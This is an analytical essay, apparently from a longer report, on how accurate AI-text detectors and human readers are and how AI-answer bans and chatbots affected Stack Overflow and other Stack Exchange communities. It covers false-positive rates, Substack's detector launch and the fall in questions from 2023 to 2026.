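*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, with the free RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output. That classifier is probably the one Stack Exchange ran on its old answers.

They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. Half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of restaurants and Amazon products. Average length ranged from 967 words for the novel excerpts to 80 for the Amazon reviews. Four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a counterpart to every human passage, on the same topic and at about the same length.

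With the threshold at 0.5, the results were:

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed (lowest and highest of the four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.25% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

All three commercial tools stayed well below the false-positive rate of 1 in 50 that Philippe had said the company could tolerate. RoBERTa flagged nearly everything. Stack Exchange had measured a false-positive rate of 18 percent for the Hugging Face detector at the same threshold, so either the classifier performs much worse on novels and résumés than on programming answers, or the two teams set it up differently.

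Jabarian and Imas also looked for the best threshold for each detector and type of text, the one with the widest gap between the share of AI passages caught and the share of human passages wrongly flagged. This makes the detectors look better, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same passages they then scored. Even so, the detectors did worse on short texts. Pangram wrongly flagged no novels, blogs or résumés, but it wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of Amazon reviews and 0.75 percent of restaurant reviews. GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of Amazon reviews, and OriginalityAI 2.2 percent of restaurant reviews.

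A third method suits moderators better. Jabarian and Imas capped the false positive rate and measured how much AI text each detector still caught. With a cap of 0.5 percent, Pangram missed less than 0.4 percent of the AI passages, OriginalityAI missed between 0.8 and 23 percent, and GPTZero missed all of them. GPTZero had apparently given its few false positives the same top score as AI text, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing.

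Jabarian and Imas then tested about 160 human passages of under 50 words. They left out OriginalityAI because it did not score some of these. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9 percent of the Amazon reviews, 2.5 percent of the restaurant reviews, and none of the blog or news passages. Its overall rate on the short passages was a little more than 1 percent, about half of GPTZero's. GPTZero missed 44 percent of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4 and Pangram missed 22 percent, but there seem to have been only nine such passages.

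An answer that names the right function and links to its documentation easily fits into 50 words. The Chicago passages included no such answers and no computer code, so they show how these tools handle short prose but not a typical Stack Overflow post.

### Testing detectors on posts from before 2019

To measure false positives on forum posts, researchers need posts that they know people wrote. They can't rely on recent posters to admit using AI, and texts they commission for a test may not resemble what people write online. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, presented at the social media conference ICWSM, avoided both problems by using old posts. Before 2019 the public had no access to GPT-2, and almost nobody could have posted convincing machine-written text. Every flag on such a post is therefore a mistake,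 as in Stack Exchange's own tests on old answers, and nobody has to judge who wrote anything. (The results are labelled "2019", so some of the posts may be from that year, when AI text was still extremely rare.)

The method cannot measure how much AI text a detector catches. Bots did post before 2019, but they mostly repeated what people had written. A more serious problem is that a detector's developers may have trained it on the same old posts as examples of human writing. That would make its errors look rarer than they are, so a high error rate is more convincing than a low one.

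Dutta and colleagues used comments on American news channels' YouTube videos and comments from three subreddits. They kept comments of more than 50 tokens, or around 40 words, because the detectors were even less reliable on shorter ones. On the old Reddit comments, the false positive rates were:

| Detector | What it looks at | r/Republican | r/democrats | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
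| RADAR | Patterns learned by competing against a paraphrasing program | 40% | 62% | 73% |
| Binoculars | Perplexity, compared between two language models | 15% | 15% | 21% |
| Ghostbuster | Word probabilities from several simpler models | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| RAIDAR | How much a language model changes the text when asked to rewrite it | 11% | 18% | 9% |

The rates on YouTube were similar, at 14 to 21 percent for RAIDAR and Ghostbuster and 66 to 69 percent for RADAR.

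The researchers had trained RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to wrongly flag only 1 percent of the human texts in their original test data. On Reddit the two detectors wrongly flagged 9 to 18 percent. A false positive rate measured on one kind of writing is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, and a moderator should ask which texts a detector's maker used to measure it. When the researchers retrained RAIDAR on old posts it had wrongly flagged, its error rate on YouTube comments fell only from 14–17 percent to 9–15 percent.

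Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors flag liberal posts more often than conservative ones and put Black and LGBTQ+ users at a disadvantage. Their evidence on political bias and on Black users is mixed. Ghostbuster flagged r/Republican more often than r/democrats, and r/BlackPeopleTwitter had the highest flagging rates from two detectors and the lowest from the other two. The evidence is stronger for YouTube comments about LGBTQ+ people, where Ghostbuster wrongly flagged 27 to 30 percent, compared with 17 to 21 percent of general comments.

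None of this contradicts the Chicago test, because Dutta and colleagues did not include Pangram, GPTZero or OriginalityAI. Two smaller tests have used the same method on Pangram. For *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a teacher ran it on 278 responses that students had written before ChatGPT, and it labelled them all human. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports another writer's test on 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024, with the same result. With samples this small, the actual false-positive rate for each kind of text could still be as high as 1 or 2 percent.

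### One wrong flag in 10,000

Max Spero, chief executive of the AI detection company Pangram, estimates that its tool has a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*.

The largest outside check of Pangram was not fully independent, since one of the researchers, Bradley Emi, co-founded the company. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram on 9,687 English texts that they were confident people had written, and it flagged none as AI. This result fits the company's figure, but it is also consistent with a true false positive rate as high as 1 in 3,200. The documents in their full collection averaged 751 words, much longer than most forum answers.

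Suppose that people write 10,000 answers a week on a site, about half as many as Stack Overflow received in April 2023, and that the site runs a detector on all of them:

| Where the rate comes from | False positive rate | People's answers wrongly flagged each week |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram's own estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Highest rate that fits the result of Desai and colleagues | 1 in 3,200 | 3 |
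| GPTZero on all the Chicago passages | 0.7% | 71 |
| Pangram on Chicago passages under 50 words | about 1.2% | about 120 |
| Binoculars on old r/democrats comments | 15% | 1,520 |

One wrong flag a week would affect about 52 answers a year. If the site also received 250 AI answers a week and the detector caught 97 percent of them, only one flag in 244 would be wrong. At the higher false-positive rate for very short passages, one flag in three would be wrong. Someone who had written 1,000 answers would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one false flag at Pangram's estimated rate, and would almost certainly get one at the higher rate.

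The real rate for a programming site must lie in that range, but none of these tests shows where. According to *Substack's AI Detector Isn't Broken*, Pangram recommends against scanning short, bulleted or formulaic text. Many good answers on Stack Overflow are all three. A site could measure its own rate in an afternoon by running the detector on its old answers.

Moderators may not need a specialised detector. Desai and colleagues asked 72 chatbots and other language models whether a person or an AI had written a text. On a sample of 860 documents, the best model's accuracy rose from 55 percent in 2024 (GPT-4o) to 94 percent in late 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2). Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly labelled one in 9,687 human texts as AI-written. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

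A chatbot can also give reasons and quote the passages it based its judgment on, for a moderator to check. But the reasons can be bad. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date earlier than the first chatbots. On texts in which an AI had reworded a person's ideas, it recognised the AI's wording 35 percent of the time when it used that argument and 80 percent of the time when it didn't.

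CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's Claude watermarks the text it writes. That gives moderators evidence they did not have in 2023, but only about text from one company's models.

### From "human or AI" to how much editing

The detectors of 2023 classified each text as human or AI. Many people now write a draft and ask a chatbot to correct or rephrase it, or get their ideas from a chatbot and write them up themselves. Desai and colleagues therefore asked separately who had the ideas in each text and who wrote the prose.

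The results show that detection is still weak when a person supplies the ideas and an AI writes or polishes the prose. On the 860-document sample, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified the prose of every fully human text and 96.5 percent of the fully AI ones. It recognised the AI's prose in only 81 percent of the mixed texts, and a trained detector called ProseLens did so in 48 percent.

Two accurate detectors can label the same post differently if they define AI writing differently. Desai and colleagues counted human text as AI prose if a language model had edited it at all. In the most lightly edited texts in their data, the model had typically changed 2 percent of the words, or two words in a 100-word answer. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain amount, so the researchers did not score it on these texts.

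Stack Overflow forbids both pasting a chatbot's answer and having a chatbot reword one's own, but the rule against rewording is much harder to enforce. Pasted answers often come with evidence outside the wording, such as ten posts in ten minutes or a function that does not exist. If a user solves the problem, tests the code and then asks a chatbot to tidy the English, the code works and the user posts at a normal speed. Moderators can then judge only by the style, and a careful writer may have a style that looks like a chatbot's.

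Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve this, because a detector sensitive enough to catch light edits will also flag more people who had no help. For schools, Jabarian and Imas suggest setting a strict limit on false positives and accepting that most texts with corrected grammar will go unflagged. On Stack Overflow, that would mean enforcing the ban on pasting and relying on people's honesty for the ban on rewording.

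Pasted AI answers are also harder to detect when they have been reworded. In the Chicago test, software that disguises AI text lowered the detection rates of all three commercial tools, though Pangram's fell much less than the others'.

Sites that use a percentage score still have to decide how much AI is too much. *Substack's AI Detector Isn't Broken* is by a writer who keeps a journal, has a chatbot draft posts from it, and then rewrites them line by line. Pangram scored one of these posts as 100 percent AI. The writer did not dispute the score, but objected that it could not show who had decided what the post was about. Who chose the subject would make no difference under Stack Overflow's rule, but it might under r/AskHistorians' view of an expert who has ChatGPT translate an answer.

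### Readers who can recognise AI text

In 2023 Stack Exchange told moderators to disregard their sense of how ChatGPT writes, because it assumed that people could not recognise AI text accurately enough. That is true of most people. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to recognise AI-written descriptions of a person and were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, which is about chance. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55 percent. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test of 63 university lecturers who recognised 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human ones, so they mistook more than a third of the human texts for AI.

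But people who often use chatbots for writing are far better at spotting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine native English speakers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Each batch had 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines and 30 that a language model had written from the same headlines. The four readers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 57 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52 percent of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

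The fifth reader edited AI text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all of them did well on the same batch. The five read 300 articles, including some that the researchers had reworded to avoid detection, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. They had no training or feedback.

The five readers' combined vote did not flag any of the 150 human-written articles as AI-written. That is just enough articles to be 95 percent confident that the vote's false positive rate is below 1 in 50, the limit Philippe had set for the company. Individually, the readers wrongly flagged between 1.3 and 12 percent of the human-written articles, and only two stayed within the limit. One reader caught nearly all the articles by the first two models but only 5 of the 60 by a newer one, o1-pro, because that reader took informal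 writing as a sign of a human author.

So the company was wrong to assume that nobody can recognise AI text, but it had good reason not to let one moderator suspend a user on instinct. Stack Overflow's moderators had handled thousands of suspect answers and were probably more like the experts than the other four readers were. Experience may not be enough, though, because a moderator who wrongly deletes an answer often never learns of the mistake.

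A panel of five readers would also be slow. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 an article, or $15 to $30 an hour, which implies four to eight minutes per reader and 20 to 40 minutes of combined time for a five-person vote. That included writing a paragraph of explanation, and forum answers are shorter than the articles, but a vote could still take longer than checking whether an answer works. Voting makes more sense for a disputed suspension than for an ordinary flag.

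Tiredness is another problem. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news texts, participants could not tell human writing from AI writing overall. They improved over their first 15 to 20 judgments, but after about 30 they became less accurate and called more and more of the texts fake. Moderators working through a backlog of flags may also become less accurate and flag too much as AI-written.

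All these readers judged continuous prose, and Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) reports that one informed reader correctly identified 108 of 120 introductions to technical research articles but mistook six human introductions for AI. That is too many errors to justify punishing people. The study of moderators' accuracy that Stack Exchange promised in August 2023 would be a more direct test than any of these.

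### What false accusations cost: the case of Substack

Substack, a newsletter platform, gave its readers a Pangram button on 21 July 2026. Readers can scan any post or comment of more than 100 words published since then to see estimates of how much is human, AI-assisted and AI-generated. Substack does not remove or demote posts because of the result. Writers can add a statement about how they work, report a scan they think is wrong, or switch detection off for a post, in which case readers see that detection is unavailable.

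Many writers were angry, and several called the feature a witch hunt. Some who used AI openly thought the label unfair, while others who did not use it feared for their reputations. The chief executive, Chris Best, said that Substack did not oppose people using AI to assist their work, but that "people should know what they're getting".

Two days before the launch, the essayist Freddie deBoer had described how a reader accused him of using AI in an essay from the year before (deBoer, 2026, *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*). Pangram rated one section of about 300 words as 100 percent AI, with high confidence. DeBoer knew that a denial would not convince anyone, so he paid for a licence and ran the whole essay of about 5,000 words. Pangram rated it 100 percent human, also with high confidence, although it contained the same section. It also rated smaller pieces of that section as human. DeBoer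 noted that many people take "100% AI" to mean that Pangram is certain, when the figure is the share of the text it attributes to AI.

In *Does Pangram Work on Substack?*, Karo (2026) tested two passages transcribed from technical meetings, of 65 and 52 words, and Pangram labelled both as entirely AI. One writer's case is weak evidence of how often such errors happen, but they matter to moderators, who often see only a few paragraphs. Substack's 100-word minimum would have prevented both errors, but a forum that adopted it would leave many answers unchecked.

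Detection errors can also hurt writers and change how they write. In *I'm Deleting Substack Because of AI*, Lizabeth (2026) describes writing a post in a notes app and cutting sentences to lower its score, but Pangram rated it 67 percent AI. Months later, Pangram rated the same text as fully human. By then Lizabeth had turned detection off and felt humiliated by the accusations. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw said that a prospective client had rejected a sample after several detectors flagged it. The client said the decision was based on experience and fit. McGraw now avoids dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose.

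On a question-and-answer site, contributors who fear being falsely flagged as AI have a reason to drop clear structure and correct grammar. Doing so would make their answers less helpful to the person who asked.

Other people think the complaints are mostly dishonest. Whitcomb calls it fraud to present AI writing as one's own, and argues that people are upset with Pangram because it catches them. If Pangram's own estimate is right, most of the people it flags have used AI. That makes things worse for the few who have not, because the more people trust a detector's accuracy, the less they believe someone it has wrongly flagged. Usually the only proof these writers have is their drafts, which they may not have kept.

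Neil Clarke edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which had to stop taking submissions temporarily in 2023 because it was receiving so many AI-written stories. He thinks some detectors could help editors who check the results, but he told NPR that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation." Makyen had similarly asked Stack Overflow's users to flag suspicious answers without saying anything to the author. Private handling protects the author's reputation with other users, but it does not restore a deleted answer or shorten a suspension. Users who appeal must still respond to evidence that the moderators keep secret.

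## 2023 to 2026: what the bans changed and why questions disappeared

Bans on AI answers took up a great deal of volunteers' time and led moderators to punish some honest writers. What the bans achieved is hard to measure, because the sites that adopted them were losing users to chatbots at the same time. Stack Overflow announced its ban five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so almost any later change on the site could be due to the ban or to ChatGPT.

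### Separating the ban from the chatbot

Researchers usually estimate the effect of a ban with a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose two sites each get 100 questions a week. One bans AI answers and falls to 80, while the other has no ban and falls to 90. Researchers assume that both sites would have lost the same number without a ban, so they subtract the second site's loss of 10 from the first site's loss of 20 and attribute the remaining 10 to the ban.

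The assumption fails if something else affected the two sites differently. If chatbots are better at the first site's subject, ChatGPT alone might have taken 20 questions from it and 10 from the other. The ban's estimated effect would still be a loss of 10 questions, even though its true effect was zero.

In *Unraveling the Impact*, Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a subreddit for programming questions. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex in language and more positive in tone than those on the subreddit, and they received more upvotes. The wording of questions did not noticeably change. But people posted fewer questions and answers on Stack Overflow, and there were fewer first-time contributors.

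The fall in posts is weak evidence against the ban. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used data from October 2021 to March 2023 and found that activity fell significantly on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, but not in Reddit's developer communities. Stack Overflow would therefore have lost posts relative to Reddit whether or not it had banned anything.

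In the same week as the ban, the company introduced a thirty-minute wait between newcomers' answers. The wait probably also reduced the number of answers, and it gave people more time to write each one. The comparison with AskProgramming cannot separate the effect of the wait from that of the ban.

The upvotes are ambiguous too, because if moderators delete many poor answers, the average score of the remaining ones rises even if nobody writes any better. Readers still benefit, but the higher average doesn't mean that contributors are making more effort.

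In one of two further checks that avoid the timing problem, Borwankar and colleagues used Italy's temporary nationwide block on ChatGPT in 2023, months after the chatbot's release, as a second natural experiment. The results supported their findings. However, the block took ChatGPT away from people who ask questions as well as people who answer them, while Stack Overflow's rule only forbids posting its text.

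The other check was an experiment in which 440 people responded to an imagined scenario. When a site restricted AI content, contributors did more to show their own knowledge, which the researchers call compensatory knowledge signaling. An experiment can vary only the rule, so this is the best evidence that a ban itself can change how people write. It does not show how long the effect lasts on a real site, where people may ignore the rule.

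### Eighteen communities that banned AI at different times

The other communities on the Stack Exchange network are easier to study because they did not all act in the first week. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* took the 18 communities that had announced bans by April 2023 and matched them with communities that had no ban but were similar in age, number of questions, answers per question and other features. That left 15 communities with a ban and 85 without, which the study followed weekly from 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023.

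They first checked whether the bans reduced AI text. A detector flagged 3.6 percent of the 230,000 answers in the sample as AI-written. Before the bans, the flagged share was about the same in the communities that went on to ban AI text as in the others. Afterwards it fell sharply in the communities with a ban and rose slightly in the rest.

The 3.6 percent does not show how much of the text was AI-written, because the detector that Stack Exchange tested in 2023 wrongly flagged 8 percent of old human answers at the same threshold of 0.90. The difference between the groups is more informative, since false flags should be about as common in both. But some of the fall may have come from moderators deleting human answers that looked AI-written.

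The main results on questions and answers were:

| | Questions asked | Questions with an accepted answer within eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 communities | Up about 13% | Down 3.3 percentage points |
| Science and technology | No significant change | No significant change |
| Other subjects, such as arts, culture and daily life | Up about 25% | Down 6.7 percentage points |

The number of answers per question did not change significantly in any group.

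These were small communities. A typical one outside science and technology received about nine questions a week, so a 25 percent rise means about two more. The busiest community in the sample received roughly 525 questions in its best week, while Stack Overflow was receiving more than 20,000. The sample therefore did not include Stack Overflow, and the findings may not apply to it.

The drop in accepted answers matters more to the people asking. In the non-technical communities, about one question in five had an accepted answer within eight hours before a ban, and closer to one in eight did afterwards. The fall was concentrated in communities where chatbots gave reliable answers, as judged by two annotators who rated ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 older questions from 1 to 5. Communities whose questions involve less social interaction also slowed down more.

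Part of the delay in answering has a harmless explanation. After a ban, people in the non-technical communities asked longer and more subjective questions, which take longer to answer well, and the answers also became longer. Experienced users wrote more of both. Some of the lost answers may also have been wrong, since an accepted answer is only one that satisfied the asker, and the programmers Kabir and colleagues tested often missed errors.

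Because the bans began at different times, the researchers could compare communities that had banned AI with communities that had not yet done so, when ChatGPT was available to both. This does not fully solve the timing problem, because the data begin on the day of ChatGPT's release, an average of about five weeks before a ban and only days before the earliest ones. The researchers got similar results when they included only communities with at least a month of data from before their bans.

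A second statistical method, designed for policies that start at different times, found no significant effect across all communities together, but it did find a significant fall of 11.4 points in accepted answers within eight hours in the non-technical communities. In science and technology, the main estimate was a 6 percent rise in questions, with a margin of error from a fall of about 9 percent to a rise of about 24 percent. Bans on technical sites may have had some effect that this sample was too small to detect.

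Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, studied the same network and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared sites that had bans with synthetic controls, which are weighted mixes of sites without bans, chosen to closely match the past activity of the sites with them. They found that after the bans, there were fewer questions and answers, the quality of both was lower, and fewer problems were solved. They suggest that the human answers that replaced some of the AI answers were even worse, and that askers then lost interest.

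The disagreement probably comes partly from Stack Overflow, which dominated Wang and Zheng's sample, according to *The Double-edged Effect*. Stack Overflow lost questions to ChatGPT very quickly, and no mix of smaller sites about other subjects can show how many it would have lost without a ban. Their estimate of the damage is therefore probably too high. Their point about quality is harder to dismiss, since banning a mediocre AI answer doesn't help if a worse human answer replaces it.

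According to the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business, Shan and Qiu found that people who used AI posted almost 17 percent more answers a day, but that heavy reliance on it reduced their participation and affected the quality of their answers. They recommend moderate use over a complete ban. A site that followed this advice would have to distinguish moderate use from heavy use, which is harder than establishing whether somebody used AI at all.

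The bans did not keep chatbot prose off the network. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) tracked words that language models overuse, such as "ensure", "essential" and "furthermore", across 170 sites. In 2023 these words appeared about 14 percent more often than earlier trends predicted. The rise was about 29 percent on the third of sites where people had edited answers least often before ChatGPT, and there was no rise on the most edited third. For part of that year, moderators could do little to enforce the bans. The measure can't distinguish pasted chatbot answers from answers that people wrote and had a chatbot polish, or from answers by people who had picked up the words.

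### From 109,120 questions a month to 969

Any effect of the bans is small next to what happened to Stack Overflow's questions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from the network's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
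| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions. Users and moderators have had years to delete questions from 2014 but only weeks to delete those from September 2026, so the true decline is probably steeper than the table suggests. Deletions can noticeably lower a count within a few months. The count for July 2026 fell from 1,442 to 1,304 and then to 1,175 by late October.

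Between March 2014 and November 2022, the number of questions asked each month on Stack Overflow fell by 47 percent, or about 7 percent a year. If that rate had continued, the site would have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. The older decline therefore explains only about a quarter of the loss since ChatGPT's release.

The decline also sped up. The monthly count fell by 77 percent during 2025, and by another 77 percent in the first nine months of 2026. It may now be levelling off, since the August and September counts were close and October was on track for about 1,000.

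### Why people stopped asking

Chatbots are the most obvious cause of the decline, and the pattern of losses supports this. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) tracks Stack Overflow's questions from 2020 to 2025 and sorts them by difficulty and by how many questions the site already had on the same topic, a proxy for how much a language model could have learned about it. The losses were concentrated in easy questions and in topics with plenty of earlier material, while hard questions and topics with little earlier material were largely unaffected.

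Knowledge at Wharton describes a similar finding by Neha Sharma and Simin Li. Questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent after ChatGPT's release. Seven months later, questions that combined areas of expertise in new ways made up 40.9 percent of all posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. That share could have risen simply because there were fewer ordinary questions, so it does not show that people asked more of these questions. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of more than 30,000 people, 64 percent said they visited the site less often for simple questions.

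Comparisons between sites can mistake existing trends for effects of ChatGPT. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ran the same kind of comparison for dates when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and found "effects" as large as those published in earlier studies. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of a few percent over a few months, but ordinary drift between sites could not produce a fall of 99 percent in under four years. The study also rules out a fall of more than 3.4 percent in requests for information on Reddit.

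Social ties may explain why people left Stack Overflow but not Reddit. Burtch and colleagues found that communities with stronger social ties declined less. People on Reddit often want a conversation, which Stack Overflow's rules discourage.

Many former users blame Stack Overflow's strictness with newcomers. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, dates strict moderation to 2014 and reports that users closed or downvoted nearly half of new users' questions. This fits the long decline before ChatGPT, as does the simpler explanation that common questions had already been answered. The site has collected more than 24 million questions, so a programmer with a common problem can usually find an existing answer, and other users will close repeat questions as duplicates.

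Strict closing of questions cannot easily explain the collapse after 2022, because it was already common when the site was receiving 109,120 questions a month. But it probably made the collapse faster, because people who expect their question to be closed as a duplicate have one more reason to ask a chatbot, which answers in seconds.

In 2023 the company suspected that wrongful suspensions were driving people away. That explanation looks even weaker now, because the steepest losses came two and three years after the company had stopped most of those suspensions.

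### Newcomers who do not come back

A preprint from August 2026 shows who has been leaving the smaller sites. Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University followed seven Stack Exchange communities from 2016 to 2025, according to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026). They grouped the sites by how easily a machine can produce an answer that the reader can check. The easiest were Artificial Intelligence and Data Science, which involve a lot of code, followed by Statistics, Physics and Chemistry, and then Cooking and Travel, which depend on experience.

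The share of newcomers who were still active a year after arriving fell in all three groups:

| Communities | Before generative AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% |

Retention of people with ten or more recorded interactions did not fall significantly in any group, though in the two code-heavy communities it went from 57.7 to 54.1 percent. Those communities still shrank because too few newcomers stayed to replace the regulars lost to normal turnover. In the Data Science site's network of who answers whom, the connected core shrank from 70 users in 2019 to four in 2024.

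All seven sites use the same software, reputation system and moderation tools, but activity fell by about 80 percent from its 2020 peak in the code-heavy communities and by about 40 percent in Cooking and Travel. This difference is evidence against strict rules as the main cause of the decline. It does not rule them out, because each site's users decide how harshly to apply the tools. The median wait for a first answer also rose by two to five hours in all three groups, which gives newcomers another reason not to return.

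In the preprint, newcomers stopped returning in the largest numbers where chatbots were most useful. Borwankar and colleagues found fewer first-time contributors on Stack Overflow after December 2022, and the preprint's result makes chatbots a more likely cause of that drop than the site's ban.

### Experts who leave

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that users with high reputations were withdrawing from the site at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

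Ching's explanation is "signal compression", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem*. Experts answer for free partly because a good answer shows their expertise. If a chatbot lets anyone post something that looks as good, an expert's answer no longer stands out, and the expert has less reason to write it.

This finding and the preprint's finding that the regulars stayed can both be right, because the studies measured different things on different sites. Experts may be leaving faster than they used to and still be far more likely to stay than newcomers. In the code-heavy communities, about 54 percent of very active users remained after a year, compared with 6 percent of newcomers.

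Signal compression also has a problem as an explanation for why experts left Stack Overflow. The site bans AI answers, so an answer there should still show that its author is an expert. If experts left for this reason, they must have thought that the ban was not working or that readers no longer cared who had written an answer. The loss of questions is a simpler explanation, because people who enjoy answering need questions to answer, and by 2026 the whole site received about 32 a day.

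*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) tracked who answered questions among Stack Overflow users it classed as consumers of knowledge. After ChatGPT's release, 4,506 people who had answered before stopped, 2,802 continued, and only 611 started. About seven people stopped for each one who started, so the group of answerers shrank. Many people stop answering in any period, so ChatGPT did not cause all of these departures.

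The experts' departure probably makes the decline worse, though it probably did not start it. When fewer people answer questions, people wait longer for answers, and a chatbot looks better by comparison.

### The company's reply

On 28 October 2026 a headline about "fewer than 1000 questions a month" drew about 700 comments on Hacker News. The next day Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community published a reply that ended, "Reports of our death are, indeed, exaggerated." Slashdot quoted the reply at length.

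One of the reply's two arguments is that people still use the site, but for different things. Developers in the company's survey reported asking more advanced questions and visiting the site to check answers they had got from AI. This agrees with the research on which questions survived, but people who answer a Stack Overflow survey are more likely than most programmers to still use the site. Even if all the questions asked in September were advanced, there were only 969 of them.

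The other argument is that the public site is only one part of the company. AI developers use its archive to train and improve their models, and businesses buy Stack Internal, a private version for their own staff. The company has also started a trial of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI programs share solutions and check one another's. Chandrasekar, the chief executive, had made a similar case in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), saying that "Stack is far from dead". Many of the developers ITPro spoke to regarded the site as an archive.

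The reply is much more persuasive about the company than about the site. A business can sell an archive for years, but old answers go out of date as programming languages change. The company has argued that models need Stack Overflow's newest content, and there is now very little of it. Cornelißen thinks it is an open question whether models can learn enough about new software from documentation and code alone.

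### What a ban can still protect

A ban on AI-written answers will not bring the questions back. The largest average increase in the studies was 13 percent, which would add about 126 questions to a monthly total of 969. The technical communities in that sample showed no reliable increase.

Moderators originally could not check answers fast enough, but that problem has become less pressing. If each question still attracts about 0.74 answers, as in 2023, the site now gets about 24 answers a day, down from about 3,000 that year. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take four hours a day, which a few volunteers could manage.

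But one person could now easily swamp the site with chatbot answers. Pasting one a minute, they could reply to a whole day's questions in about half an hour, and more than half of that day's answers would then come from a chatbot. Even with the thirty-minute wait between answers for newcomers, one account could post the same number in sixteen hours.

Many of the people who still post questions have already tried a chatbot, or have come to check a chatbot's answer. A second chatbot's answer, posted under a person's name, could mislead them into thinking a human expert had confirmed the first answer.

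The ban may also help keep the remaining experts, if Ching is right about why they leave. In *The Double-edged Effect*, a larger share of answers came from experienced users after a community banned AI. This would work on Stack Overflow only if people believed moderators were enforcing the rule. With 24 answers a day, moderators have time to examine each suspicious one and ask its author about it, which they could not do in 2023.

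The archive is probably most at risk. Somebody who wants reputation does not have to wait for a new question, because they can paste answers under any of the millions of old ones that are still open. Readers arriving from a search engine will find those answers. Few people now watch these pages, so a wrong answer could stay up for a long time before anybody votes it down.
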